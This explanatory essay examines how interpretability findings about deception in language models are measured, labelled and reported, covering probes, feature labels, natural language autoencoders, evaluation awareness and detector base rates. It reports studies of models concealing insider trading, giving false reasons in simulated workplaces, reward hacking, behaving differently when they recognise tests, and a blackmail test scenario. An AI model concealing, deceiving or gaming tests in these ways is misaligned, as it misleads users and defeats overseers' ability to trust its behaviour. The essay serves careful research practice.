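# Reporting Interpretability Findings So That Readers Judge a Model's Intent Accurately

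## What do interpretability studies measure, and why do readers see intent in them?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model while it works, whereas most testing looks only at the model's output. The models studied are mostly language models, neural networks that write text one word or word fragment at a time. Researchers hope, among other things, to catch a model misleading the people who use or test it, so words such as "deception" and "concealment" appear regularly in their publications. How much readers can learn about a model's intent from such a finding depends on what the researchers measured and how they worded the result.

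In an invented example, a shop uses a language model to answer its customers, and an engineer writes a one-sentence report, "While the assistant told a customer that her parcel had left the warehouse, a feature labelled 'deception' was active." The parcel was still in the warehouse. Most people would conclude from the report that the assistant had lied.

### What the engineer measured

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. These internal numbers are called activations. They change with every word the model processes, and nobody can tell what the model is doing just by looking at them.

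A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that researchers treat as standing for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If a list of activations *h* is a point in a high-dimensional space, a feature is a direction *d* in that space, and its strength at a given word is roughly the product *h·d*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that researchers use "feature" both for the direction inside the network and for the thing in the world that the direction stands for. Our engineer recorded a direction, and "deception" is a description of what it stands for, often written by another language model that looked over a sample of texts on which the feature was strong.

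A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations. They collect two kinds of text, such as true and false statements, record the model's activations on each text, and fit the classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The training texts matter a great deal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared several probes, including one trained on 129,776 responses and another trained only on the answers yes and no to the question "Are you a helpful AI?"

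Steering and ablation change a model's activations, while features and probes only read them. To steer, researchers add a feature while the model is running, replacing the activation *h* with *h + αd*, where *d* is the feature's direction and *α* sets the strength. To ablate, they remove the feature, replacing *h* with *h − (h·d)d* if *d* has length one. They then check whether the model's behaviour changes. The result depends on the steering strength. In the experiments of *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), steering towards honesty worked best at a strength of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonest outcomes fell further, but more runs ended in invalid outcomes.

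### Four claims in one sentence

A reader can take at least four claims from the engineer's sentence:

1. The signal was present while the model wrote the reply.
2. The label is accurate, so that the signal stands for deception and not for something that tends to accompany it.
3. The signal affected what the model wrote.
4. The model was pursuing a goal of deceiving the customer.

The recording supports the claim of presence and nothing beyond it. (Even presence involves a choice, since someone had to decide how strong a feature must be to count as active.)

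One recording cannot show whether the label is accurate, so it has to be tested on many texts. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight truth, lie and deception probes from earlier work on cases where the correct answer disobeyed an instruction and the wrong answer followed it. A model was given a sum, 7 + 6, and told to answer in square brackets. The correct answer was written in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]". The researchers scored each probe by how reliably it ranked correct answers above wrong ones, with 1 for perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for exactly backwards ranking. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception ranked answers exactly backwards on another of the tests. These probes had apparently learned, in large part, to detect whether the model was following instructions. Honesty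 and obedience had gone together in their training texts, so training had not taught the probes to distinguish them. The fault looks at least partly repairable, because a new probe whose training texts included cases where the instruction demanded a false answer scored 1.0 on the same test. Its makers expect that other confusions remain to be found.

Even if a label is accurate, the signal it describes may have no effect on what the model does. Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of how people come to see minds in machines. Williams and colleagues describe a related requirement from philosophers, that an internal state counts as a belief only if the system uses it, so that it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. Researchers need an intervention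 such as steering or ablation to show that a model uses a signal. A failed intervention is hard to interpret, though, because the direction that best predicts a behaviour can differ from the direction that best controls it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) discuss this discrepancy in *Position*, a paper on the standards of evidence in this field.

Now suppose the engineer ablates the feature and the false sentence about the parcel disappears. This shows that the feature contributed to the sentence, but a feature for soothing annoyed customers or for staying in character could have contributed in the same way. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the general point that an intervention that makes a model more truthful shows control over something connected with truthful output, but doesn't show whether the model favoured the falsehood because it would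 mislead someone. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, researchers could predict a model's deceptive behaviour from activations recorded before the model acted, and could change that behaviour by steering. Because they had sorted their examples by what the model did, they describe their signals as predictors of behaviour and decline to call them direct evidence of deceptive intent.

### What intent to deceive would require

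What counts as evidence that a model aims to deceive depends on how deception is defined. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. In its example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects the talk to be about C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him.

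Applied to a language model, the definition requires that the model wrote something false, that it had a more accurate representation of the truth than the one it gave, and that it wrote the falsehood because the other party's false belief served a goal the model had. Strictly, only lying requires a false statement. A person can deceive with a true sentence that suggests something false, or by packing a suitcase in view of a thief, so a model could presumably deceive without writing anything untrue. The parcel story as told includes a false statement but gives no information about the other two conditions.

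Whether language models have beliefs or goals at all is controversial, and one way researchers have dealt with this is to define substitutes by their function. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) treats states as belief-like and desire-like if together they guide a system's behaviour towards what it "desires", given what it "believes". By this definition, even a thermostat has such states in an extremely limited form. For Berger, strategic deception also requires that the system represent the claim as false, desire that the other party believe it, and represent its own behaviour as a way to bring about that belief. The last requirement is easy to overlook, and a feature labelled "deception" provides little evidence about whether a model meets it.

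The other way to define deception is to leave the goal out. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, calls a system deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. It does not strictly require that the system have a goal of producing those beliefs. This definition is sensible for counting harms, but a reader who understands the word in its traditional sense will mistake it for a claim about intent.

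We can test for goals, at least in part, by asking what an agent would have done in different circumstances. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a formal version by Ward and colleagues, in which an outcome was intentional if the agent would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In the parcel example, we would ask whether the assistant would still have written its message if the customer were certain to believe that her parcel had left, whatever the assistant wrote.

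Shkolnikov ran an experiment in this spirit on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had traded on a secret tip about a merger and now had to tell a manager whether it had received non-public information. In some versions the manager already knew about the tip, so concealing it could not mislead her. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when she did not know than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is much closer to evidence of intent than an active feature is, because the behaviour depended on whether there was anyone to mislead. But the effect varied with phrasing, from 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question had a positive form to 8 points and 1 point when it had a negative one. The experiment also does not show whose goal the concealment served. Spelling out the tactic of concealment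 in the prompt raised the preference by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving only an objective and a reason to conceal. Shkolnikov concludes that the source of an unprompted strategy remains unidentified.

### Other explanations of the same signal

The engineer's recording could have several explanations that don't involve the model intending to deceive the customer. Perhaps her message accused the shop of fraud, and the feature was active because the text was *about* deception. Gupta and colleagues found that deception probes often fire when a model recites a deceptive line as an actor would, or translates one.

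A model may also make a false statement because it is playing a part. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a test in which the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The test's scoring rules would count this response as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real, and if it was writing fiction, it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

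The shop may also have instructed the assistant to tell every customer that the goods were on their way, in which case the shop intended to deceive her. Sometimes an instruction produces a falsehood that no one asked for. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation. It seems more likely that the model was combining its training to refuse such requests with the demand for one letter.

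Finally, the model may simply be mistaken. If the warehouse database was out of date, the model had no more accurate representation of the truth to contradict. A prompt can also change what a model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They think it is better to describe the prompt as having changed Gemini's beliefs than to describe Gemini as lying about its identity.

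The behaviour can still be harmful. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately count a falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a conspiracy theorist, because the user sees the same wrong content either way. This definition is reasonable for their purpose, but a probe could identify lies perfectly by it and still reveal nothing about intent.

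### Why readers supply the intent

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human mental states or traits to something that is not human. People do it on very little evidence. Freire and colleagues cite two examples. Viewers of an animation by the psychologists Heider and Simmel saw triangles and circles moving about and described pursuit, conflict and fear, and users of the early chatbot ELIZA credited a simple program with understanding. One evolutionary explanation is that mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator is far less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. Language models strengthen the tendency because, until recently, only people produced fluent speech. A report like the engineer's gives readers two further reasons to see intent. Its label is a word for a human act, and the measurement comes from inside the system, where one might expect to find the real motive.

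Describing a system as if it had intentions is still often useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program's next move by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing its code. Smith and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts its behaviour. But Freire and colleagues hold that adopting the stance implies nothing about the system's real nature, and that claims about real intentions need separate support.

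On either view, the stance is harder to apply to a language model than to an animal. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, where knowing any two allows a fair guess at the third. We can mostly take a dog's desires for granted and infer its beliefs from what it does, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, so a false sentence fits many combinations of the two. A reader who immediately concludes "it knew, and it wanted to mislead her" has picked one combination, probably because that one would fit a human shop assistant.

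### Two ways of being wrong

A judgment is calibrated when it is held with the confidence that the evidence warrants. Readers of interpretability findings can fall short of this by seeing intent that is absent or by dismissing intent that is present. The innocent explanations listed above make the second error fairly easy, because a reader who looks for a role or an instruction to explain away a finding can almost always find one.

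A detector's failure to activate is also weak evidence that a model isn't deceiving anyone. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), researchers had models play a game that gave them an opportunity to lie, and examined features that an automatic procedure had labeled with terms such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". These features stayed inactive in most examples of plain lying, and the only one that responded reliably had a label about secrecy in interactions. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* offers a possible explanation, arguing that deception need not correspond to any single feature. A chess program that searches through possible moves can determine that one move is better than another without any one part of its code containing that fact. An intention to deceive might likewise be spread over many processes, none of which a researcher would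 label "deception".

How harmful a mistake would be is separate from how likely it is. Gupta and colleagues consider the objection that demanding strong evidence is a poor strategy if overlooking a deceptive system could be catastrophic and a false alarm would only waste resources. Calls for more evidence, for example, delayed tobacco regulation for years. They accept that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, but they object to describing it as strong, which they think diverts limited safety resources and damages the field's credibility. The shop would be right to investigate the engineer's finding at once, while considering a lie only somewhat more likely than before. How much more likely depends largely on how often the same feature is active when the assistant is telling customers the truth.

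## What should an internal feature be called?

A large model has too many features for people to name, so the word "deception" in the engineer's report probably came from another language model. What a reader can infer from the word depends on how that model generated it and how researchers tested it.

### How a feature gets its label

Many labelled features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few directions from a large set. Training rewards accurate rebuilding from few directions. It does not reward directions for making sense to a person, as Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), so the names have to be added afterwards.

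To name a feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of texts and pick out the passages that activate the feature most strongly. They ask a language model what these passages have in common and use its answer as the label. To score the label, they give a language model the label and some new passages, without the activations, and ask it to predict which passages activate the feature.

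*Sparse Transformer* (2026), a paper about a network built to be easy to interpret, includes a typical version of this test. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons, the individual units of the network. It then used only each neuron's description to sort 20 new passages by whether they activated that neuron, which ten of them did. Guessing would score 0.5. Scores averaged 0.866 for the new network's neurons, or about 17 of 20 passages sorted correctly, and 0.667 for those of an ordinary network of the same width.

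A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, at least on texts like those in the test. But a label can also score well by describing something that merely accompanies what the feature responds to. Suppose the engineer's feature responds to angry customers. If most of the angry messages in the collection accuse somebody of cheating, "deception" will score about as well as "anger", and only unusual texts, such as a polite message containing a lie, will distinguish the two labels. The test in *Sparse Transformer* was also more likely to include strong activations than weak ones, so the score is weaker evidence about faint activations, and the engineer's may have been faint.

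Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared automated interpretability scores for trained networks with scores for networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the trained parameters of Pythia, a family of open language models, with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the normal and randomised versions, and had a Llama model label and test 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored lower. A control in which every occurrence of a word received a fresh random code scored close to chance.

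Heap and colleagues suspect that a random network has features to label because text has a structure of its own, which even a random network passes on or amplifies. The random networks' features tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, and "active on the word 'parcel'" would be an accurate label for such a feature. Features in the later layers of trained networks responded to more varied wording. The score measures how well a description fits a set of texts, and a good fit is no evidence that the network learned the concept or computes anything with it. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks and better measures of how abstract a feature is. For a label like "deception", measuring abstractness seems more pressing, since a reader would want to know whether the feature responds to many ways of misleading people or mostly to words like "lie" and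 "fraud".

### Four labels for one signal

The engineer could have named the same signal in at least four ways. The wording and the number in this table are invented.

| Kind of label | Example | What it asserts | What the reader must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Feature 4117 | This is the same direction as in other reports with that number | Everything about its meaning |
| Operational | "Strongest on texts in which someone misleads someone" | When the signal appears | That the pattern also holds in customer chats |
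| Functional | "Adding it makes false delivery messages more frequent" | What a change in the signal does to behaviour | Why it has this effect, and whether it does so at its natural strength |
| Mentalistic | "The assistant is deceiving the customer" | An act with a purpose | That someone has tested for the purpose |

Naming a feature by number cannot mislead anyone, but it gives people outside the project nothing to learn from or object to. An operational label has the advantage that anyone with access to the model and the texts can check whether it is wrong. A functional label needs evidence from an intervention such as steering, which the automatic labelling procedure does not include.

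The table leaves out "deception" on its own because it would fit in two rows. A researcher may use it as shorthand for "texts about deception", while a reader takes it to mean something the model is doing. Compounds such as "functional emotions" carry a similar risk because the adjective is easy to drop when repeating the phrase.

### Labels that read like thoughts

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that replaces the short label with several lines of English. A natural language autoencoder describes a single activation directly, without using an intermediate set of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports tests of autoencoders for three Anthropic models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

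The autoencoder has two modules, both made from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* at the point where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a text *z* about it. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer from which the activation came, reads *z* and produces an activation *R(z)* of its own. Training tries to minimise the error

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R(z)*‖²

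over a large number of activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the original activation as target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a close reconstruction. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction, and their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

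The formula doesn't measure whether a description is true or even readable, so a private code would score as well as English. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The descriptions are in English because of a preparatory stage before reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each, and trained both modules on the answers. Claude saw only the text, not the activations. The researchers acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style it had learned.

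The verbaliser's output reads like a report of thoughts largely because of how it was trained. It first learned from one model's guesses about what another model was thinking. It is also a version of Claude and, as Šekrst and Geld note, acquired its vocabulary for describing itself in training. An autoencoder can write "I suspect" before a useful clue to the activation, and those words will survive training whether or not they are accurate, as long as they don't make the activation harder to reconstruct.

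Anthropic's most prominent use of the method concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model recognises tests, its good behaviour in them may not carry over to real use. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity for blackmail because it learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. In the paper's example, the model declined and wrote nothing about a test, but the autoencoder produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports signs of awareness in 16% of cases in another test, which concerned destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and under 1% for ordinary conversations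 on claude.ai.

These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 words or word fragments from the model's responses, generated an explanation for each, and had a language model grade the explanations. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 grades was positive. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they marked by hand. But even a grader that erred independently on one explanation in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and warn that a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, it showed less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because 50 samples from a response of several thousand words mostly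 missed the relevant passage.

The choice of label depends even more on what the grader accepted as awareness. One of the paper's SWE-bench examples is the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format", and another example, from a set of science questions, only mentions a "GPQA-style question". A student can recognise a typical textbook problem without suspecting anything about the person who set it, and some of the 26% may be this kind of recognition. Anthropic's summary describes the figure as the share of problems on which Claude "is aware it is being evaluated", and a reader who has just seen the quotation about manipulation will probably imagine something closer to suspicion.

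Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. They compared transcripts from 16 evaluations with 50 transcripts of real coding sessions at Anthropic. The method flagged two of the coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. In all six evaluations where the researchers tried steering the model, the measure rose when they steered it towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough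 to be noise.

The checks make it hard to argue that the explanations are pure invention. Something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use, and the autoencoder detects it. But Šekrst and Geld object that none of the three checks shows that this signal is a belief. A state that responded to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. Their objection seems right even for steering, the most direct check, because the researchers derived the steering direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. The evidence supports calling the feature "a signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use", but nothing stronger.

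Another experiment comes closer to the model's reasons. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the autoencoder's explanation, changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more frequent, and more so than with a random direction. The paper takes this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's "latent belief". Šekrst and Geld think that the edited direction may simply have worked like a new instruction. On either reading the state influenced the answer, which would justify a functional label. (The behaviour was also fragile, and small changes to the prompt altered it.)

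### Invented detail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn repeatedly that the explanations contain falsehoods. When the model was completing a couplet about a rabbit, the autoencoder quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The frequency of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even though deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The researchers advise reading for themes and confirming any conclusion by another method. They also point out that all these results concern claims about the input text. Claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked against a text.

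Independent results are less favorable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judging model found that 76% to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The explanations still contained a lot of information about the activations. A different model, given only an explanation from one of the released autoencoders, could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

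Šekrst and Geld explain how both can be true. For example, a state might be explained as being active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half is enough to locate the activation. The second half, which is the part readers care about, improves the reconstruction only if its wording happens to help, and a false account of the state's purpose could help just as much. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor of one released autoencoder could distinguish right explanations from wrong ones. The right explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against an explanation that differed from it in a single false claim, it won only 60.2% of the time in a sample of 35, where chance would give 50%. The false claims were about the text of the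 conversation, which should be the easy case, and the sample is too small to show that the reconstructor does better than chance.

The method is still evidently valuable as a source of ideas to test. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an automated auditor look for it. The auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when the auditor had other interpretability tools.

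The paper interprets such output carefully in one of its cases. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The autoencoder's explanations referred to deception at the word where the model gave its answer, but not before it. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of which features had influenced the answer indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. It would have been accurate to report that "a deception signal was active while the model misreported a tool's result", but nearly every reader would have wrongly concluded that the model had planned to deceive the user.

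Šekrst and Geld call the technical paper careful and blame the public summary, whose title describes turning "Claude's thoughts into text". But the paper deserves some of the blame too, because its abstract describes cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated, and the caveat that the model's beliefs are unobservable appears only later.

### Wishful mnemonics and talking apes

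In the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then credited the programs with the abilities those names implied. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" and proposed calling a routine something like G0034 to see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything. Interpretability researchers start with the kind of neutral names McDermott recommended, because a sparse autoencoder's features are identified only by number. Wishful names appear when a language model reads a feature's top passages and replaces its number with a word.

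*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) draws a warning from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Admirers took this as a new compound word, though Washoe might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and a "sentence" of 16 signs turned out to be a repeated plea for an orange. Calling the sequence a sentence assumed that it had grammar. Most researchers had not thought to rule out the simpler explanation that Nim kept signing until food arrived.

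Summerfield and colleagues see a similar danger in research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. In one study they review, a prompt told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous information. The model did so, and the study described it as underperforming "strategically". They recommend relying less on anecdotes, using control conditions, stating theories clearly and avoiding "unwarranted mentalistic language". The word "unwarranted" implies that researchers may use mentalistic words when they can justify them. They stress that they want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

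Gupta and colleagues likewise do not reject human terms as such, but they complain that researchers use the same term for different things. For example, one benchmark of "situational awareness" consists of tasks on a Linux computer and another mostly of written questions, so a model could be "aware" by one and not by the other. Intention is harder still to measure, and deception and power-seeking depend on it, so researchers measure a substitute and give it the same name. The remedy is to define the term by observable criteria. The engineer, for instance, could define "concealment" as a reply that contradicts a record the assistant has read, and that becomes rarer when the customer already knows the truth. A reader could disagree with that definition but would know what the engineer had found.

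### What "know" means in a headline

*Models know when they're reward hacking*, published in September 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, is a good test of these standards. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure used to grade a model's work without doing the work, for example by copying an answer key. The title uses "know" without qualification, but the text puts the word in quotation marks, and a note explains that the signal is a direction found by "difference-in-means from simple synthetic code examples". To find such a direction, researchers average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of examples and subtract one average from the other.

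Goodfire considers whether this direction might be a spurious correlation, and responds with passages from the internet that activate it strongly. One is about manufacturers who design computers to do well in speed tests rather than in normal use. Another describes a program that converted aerial photographs into maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the images. These passages support an operational label such as "gaming a measure", but they count against the title, because the direction activates strongly even when the model is only reading about a computer manufacturer and not hacking anything. Strong activation alone therefore cannot mean that the model knows it is cheating at that moment.

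"Know" would be warranted only if the signal represented the model's own conduct and the model used it in some way. To help determine what the signal represents, researchers could tell the model that copying the solution is allowed. This should weaken a signal for rule-breaking but not a signal for a certain kind of code. The term "reward hacking" is also a complication because it is broad. Goodfire applies it to models that reproduce a solution from memory when they should have worked it out, which a model could presumably do without representing it as cheating.

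The research may still be very useful. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by language models that read the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data. A monitor can do this even if the model doesn't know it is reward hacking. A better title would be the phrase "a clear internal signal in models that accompanies reward hacking", which appears in the line beneath Goodfire's heading.

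### The case for mentalistic words

The strongest reason to keep mentalistic words is that they help people predict what a model will do, as Dennett's intentional stance suggests. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations described the user as really a native Russian speaker well before the model switched languages and before anything obvious in the message suggested this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that the model had learned to look for hidden native speakers. They searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. It was natural to think of the model as having a mistaken belief about the user, and thinking of it that way helped lead to the faulty training data.

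But the useful part of that description was that the user spoke Russian, and "the model represents the user as a Russian speaker" would have led to the same search. A mental verb should add predictions of its own. "It knows that it is cheating" does add some, such as that the model will behave differently when cheating is allowed, or will hide the evidence when someone is watching. Researchers who have confirmed such predictions have a good argument for using the verb, but a direction and the passages that activate it most are not enough.

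Mentalistic words such as "deception" are also short, whereas a full description such as "the signal that is strongest on texts in which someone misleads someone" is tedious to repeat. Researchers can instead define a short operational name once, such as "misleading-text signal", and use it throughout. The name is ugly, but readers can still understand it in a summary that omits the definition, where they could take "deception" to mean that the model is deceiving someone.

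The argument about risk is harder to answer. A manager who reads that feature 4117 exceeded its threshold in some customer chats will probably stop reading, even if the assistant really is misleading people. Dry wording can make a serious problem sound like a matter for technicians. Doubts about intent can have the same effect. Such doubts arose in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), a study of AI agents in a simulated company. Two employees privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, and their agents had to justify the choice of tasks without revealing the real reason. Of 135 agents that pursued the employee's wish, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. Many convinced themselves that their claims were not really false. Taraz and colleagues accept that this weakens the case for calling the behavior deception in the strict philosophical sense, but argue that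 it does not reduce the impact of what the agents did.

They leave intent out of their own labels and count "false claims" and "misdirection", which a reader can check against the messages the agents had seen. They keep "deception" as a general word for the behaviour and say their definition does not refer to intent. The result is alarming enough without a claim about motives. Similarly, "the assistant told 40 customers that unsent parcels were on their way" would get the shop's attention sooner than any label for a feature.

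This answer works only when there is behaviour to report. Interpretability is most valuable before a model has done anything visibly wrong, when the internal signal may be the only evidence researchers have. An operational label could make them sound less worried than they are. They can still write that they suspect concealment, as long as they also say what else would produce the same signal. If they later show that the behaviour depends on whether there is anyone to mislead, as Shkolnikov's experiment with the trading system began to do, avoiding a mentalistic word would understate the evidence.

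## How often does the signal appear when the model is not deceiving anyone?

Suppose the engineer follows the advice on naming and reports that a "misleading-text signal" was active while the assistant wrote about the parcel. The report is alarming if that signal appears in only one honest chat in a thousand, but if it appears in nine out of ten, the engineer has learned almost nothing, even if the name is accurate.

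### How far an alarm moves the odds

A detector's sensitivity is the share of deceptive cases in which the signal appears, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent cases in which it appears anyway. (Some papers give specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines these rates with the base rate, which is how common deception is among all the cases examined. The rule is easiest to use in terms of odds:

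posterior odds = prior odds × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

The prior odds are the ratio of deceptive to innocent cases before anyone looks at the signal, and the posterior odds are the same ratio among flagged cases only. The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times as common the signal is in deceptive cases as in innocent ones.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 transcripts, and the assistant was deceiving the customer in 10 of them. If the signal has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, it appears in about 9.5 of the 10 deceptive transcripts and about 100 of the 9,990 innocent ones. So only about 9% of the transcripts with the signal are deceptive, a figure called the positive predictive value. The same result follows from the prior odds of deception, which are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 95 (95% divided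 by 1%) gives posterior odds of 95 to 999, or about 1 to 10.5.

A false positive rate of 1% means that the signal appears in 1% of innocent transcripts. There are so many innocent transcripts that even 1% of them far outnumber the deceptive ones, so most alarms are false. Many people would have guessed that 99% of alarms are correct, because a 1% false positive rate sounds like a 1% chance that an alarm is false.

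If the false positive rate is instead 87%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.09, and there are about 8,700 false alarms alongside the 9.5 real ones. A flagged transcript then has a 0.11% probability of being deceptive, barely more than the 0.10% for a transcript picked at random. The table shows other cases, all with a sensitivity of 95%.

| Deceptive transcripts in 10,000 | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
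|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 9.5 | 8,691 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

The bottom row resembles many research datasets, which contain equal numbers of deceptive and honest examples. If 99% of a detector's alarms are correct on such a dataset, about 9% of the same detector's alarms would be correct in the shop.

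A signal can be useful even if only 9% of the transcripts it flags are deceptive. The shop can read about 110 flagged transcripts instead of all 10,000, and those 110 will include nearly all the deceptive ones. But it can't claim that the assistant deceived a particular customer just because that chat was flagged.

Readers can also use the false positive rate alone to calculate the most that an alarm could raise the odds of deception. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and sensitivity can't exceed 100%. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds by at most 100 when the false positive rate is 1%, and by at most 1.15 when it is 87%. High sensitivity alone doesn't show that an alarm is informative, because a signal that is always active has a sensitivity of 100%.

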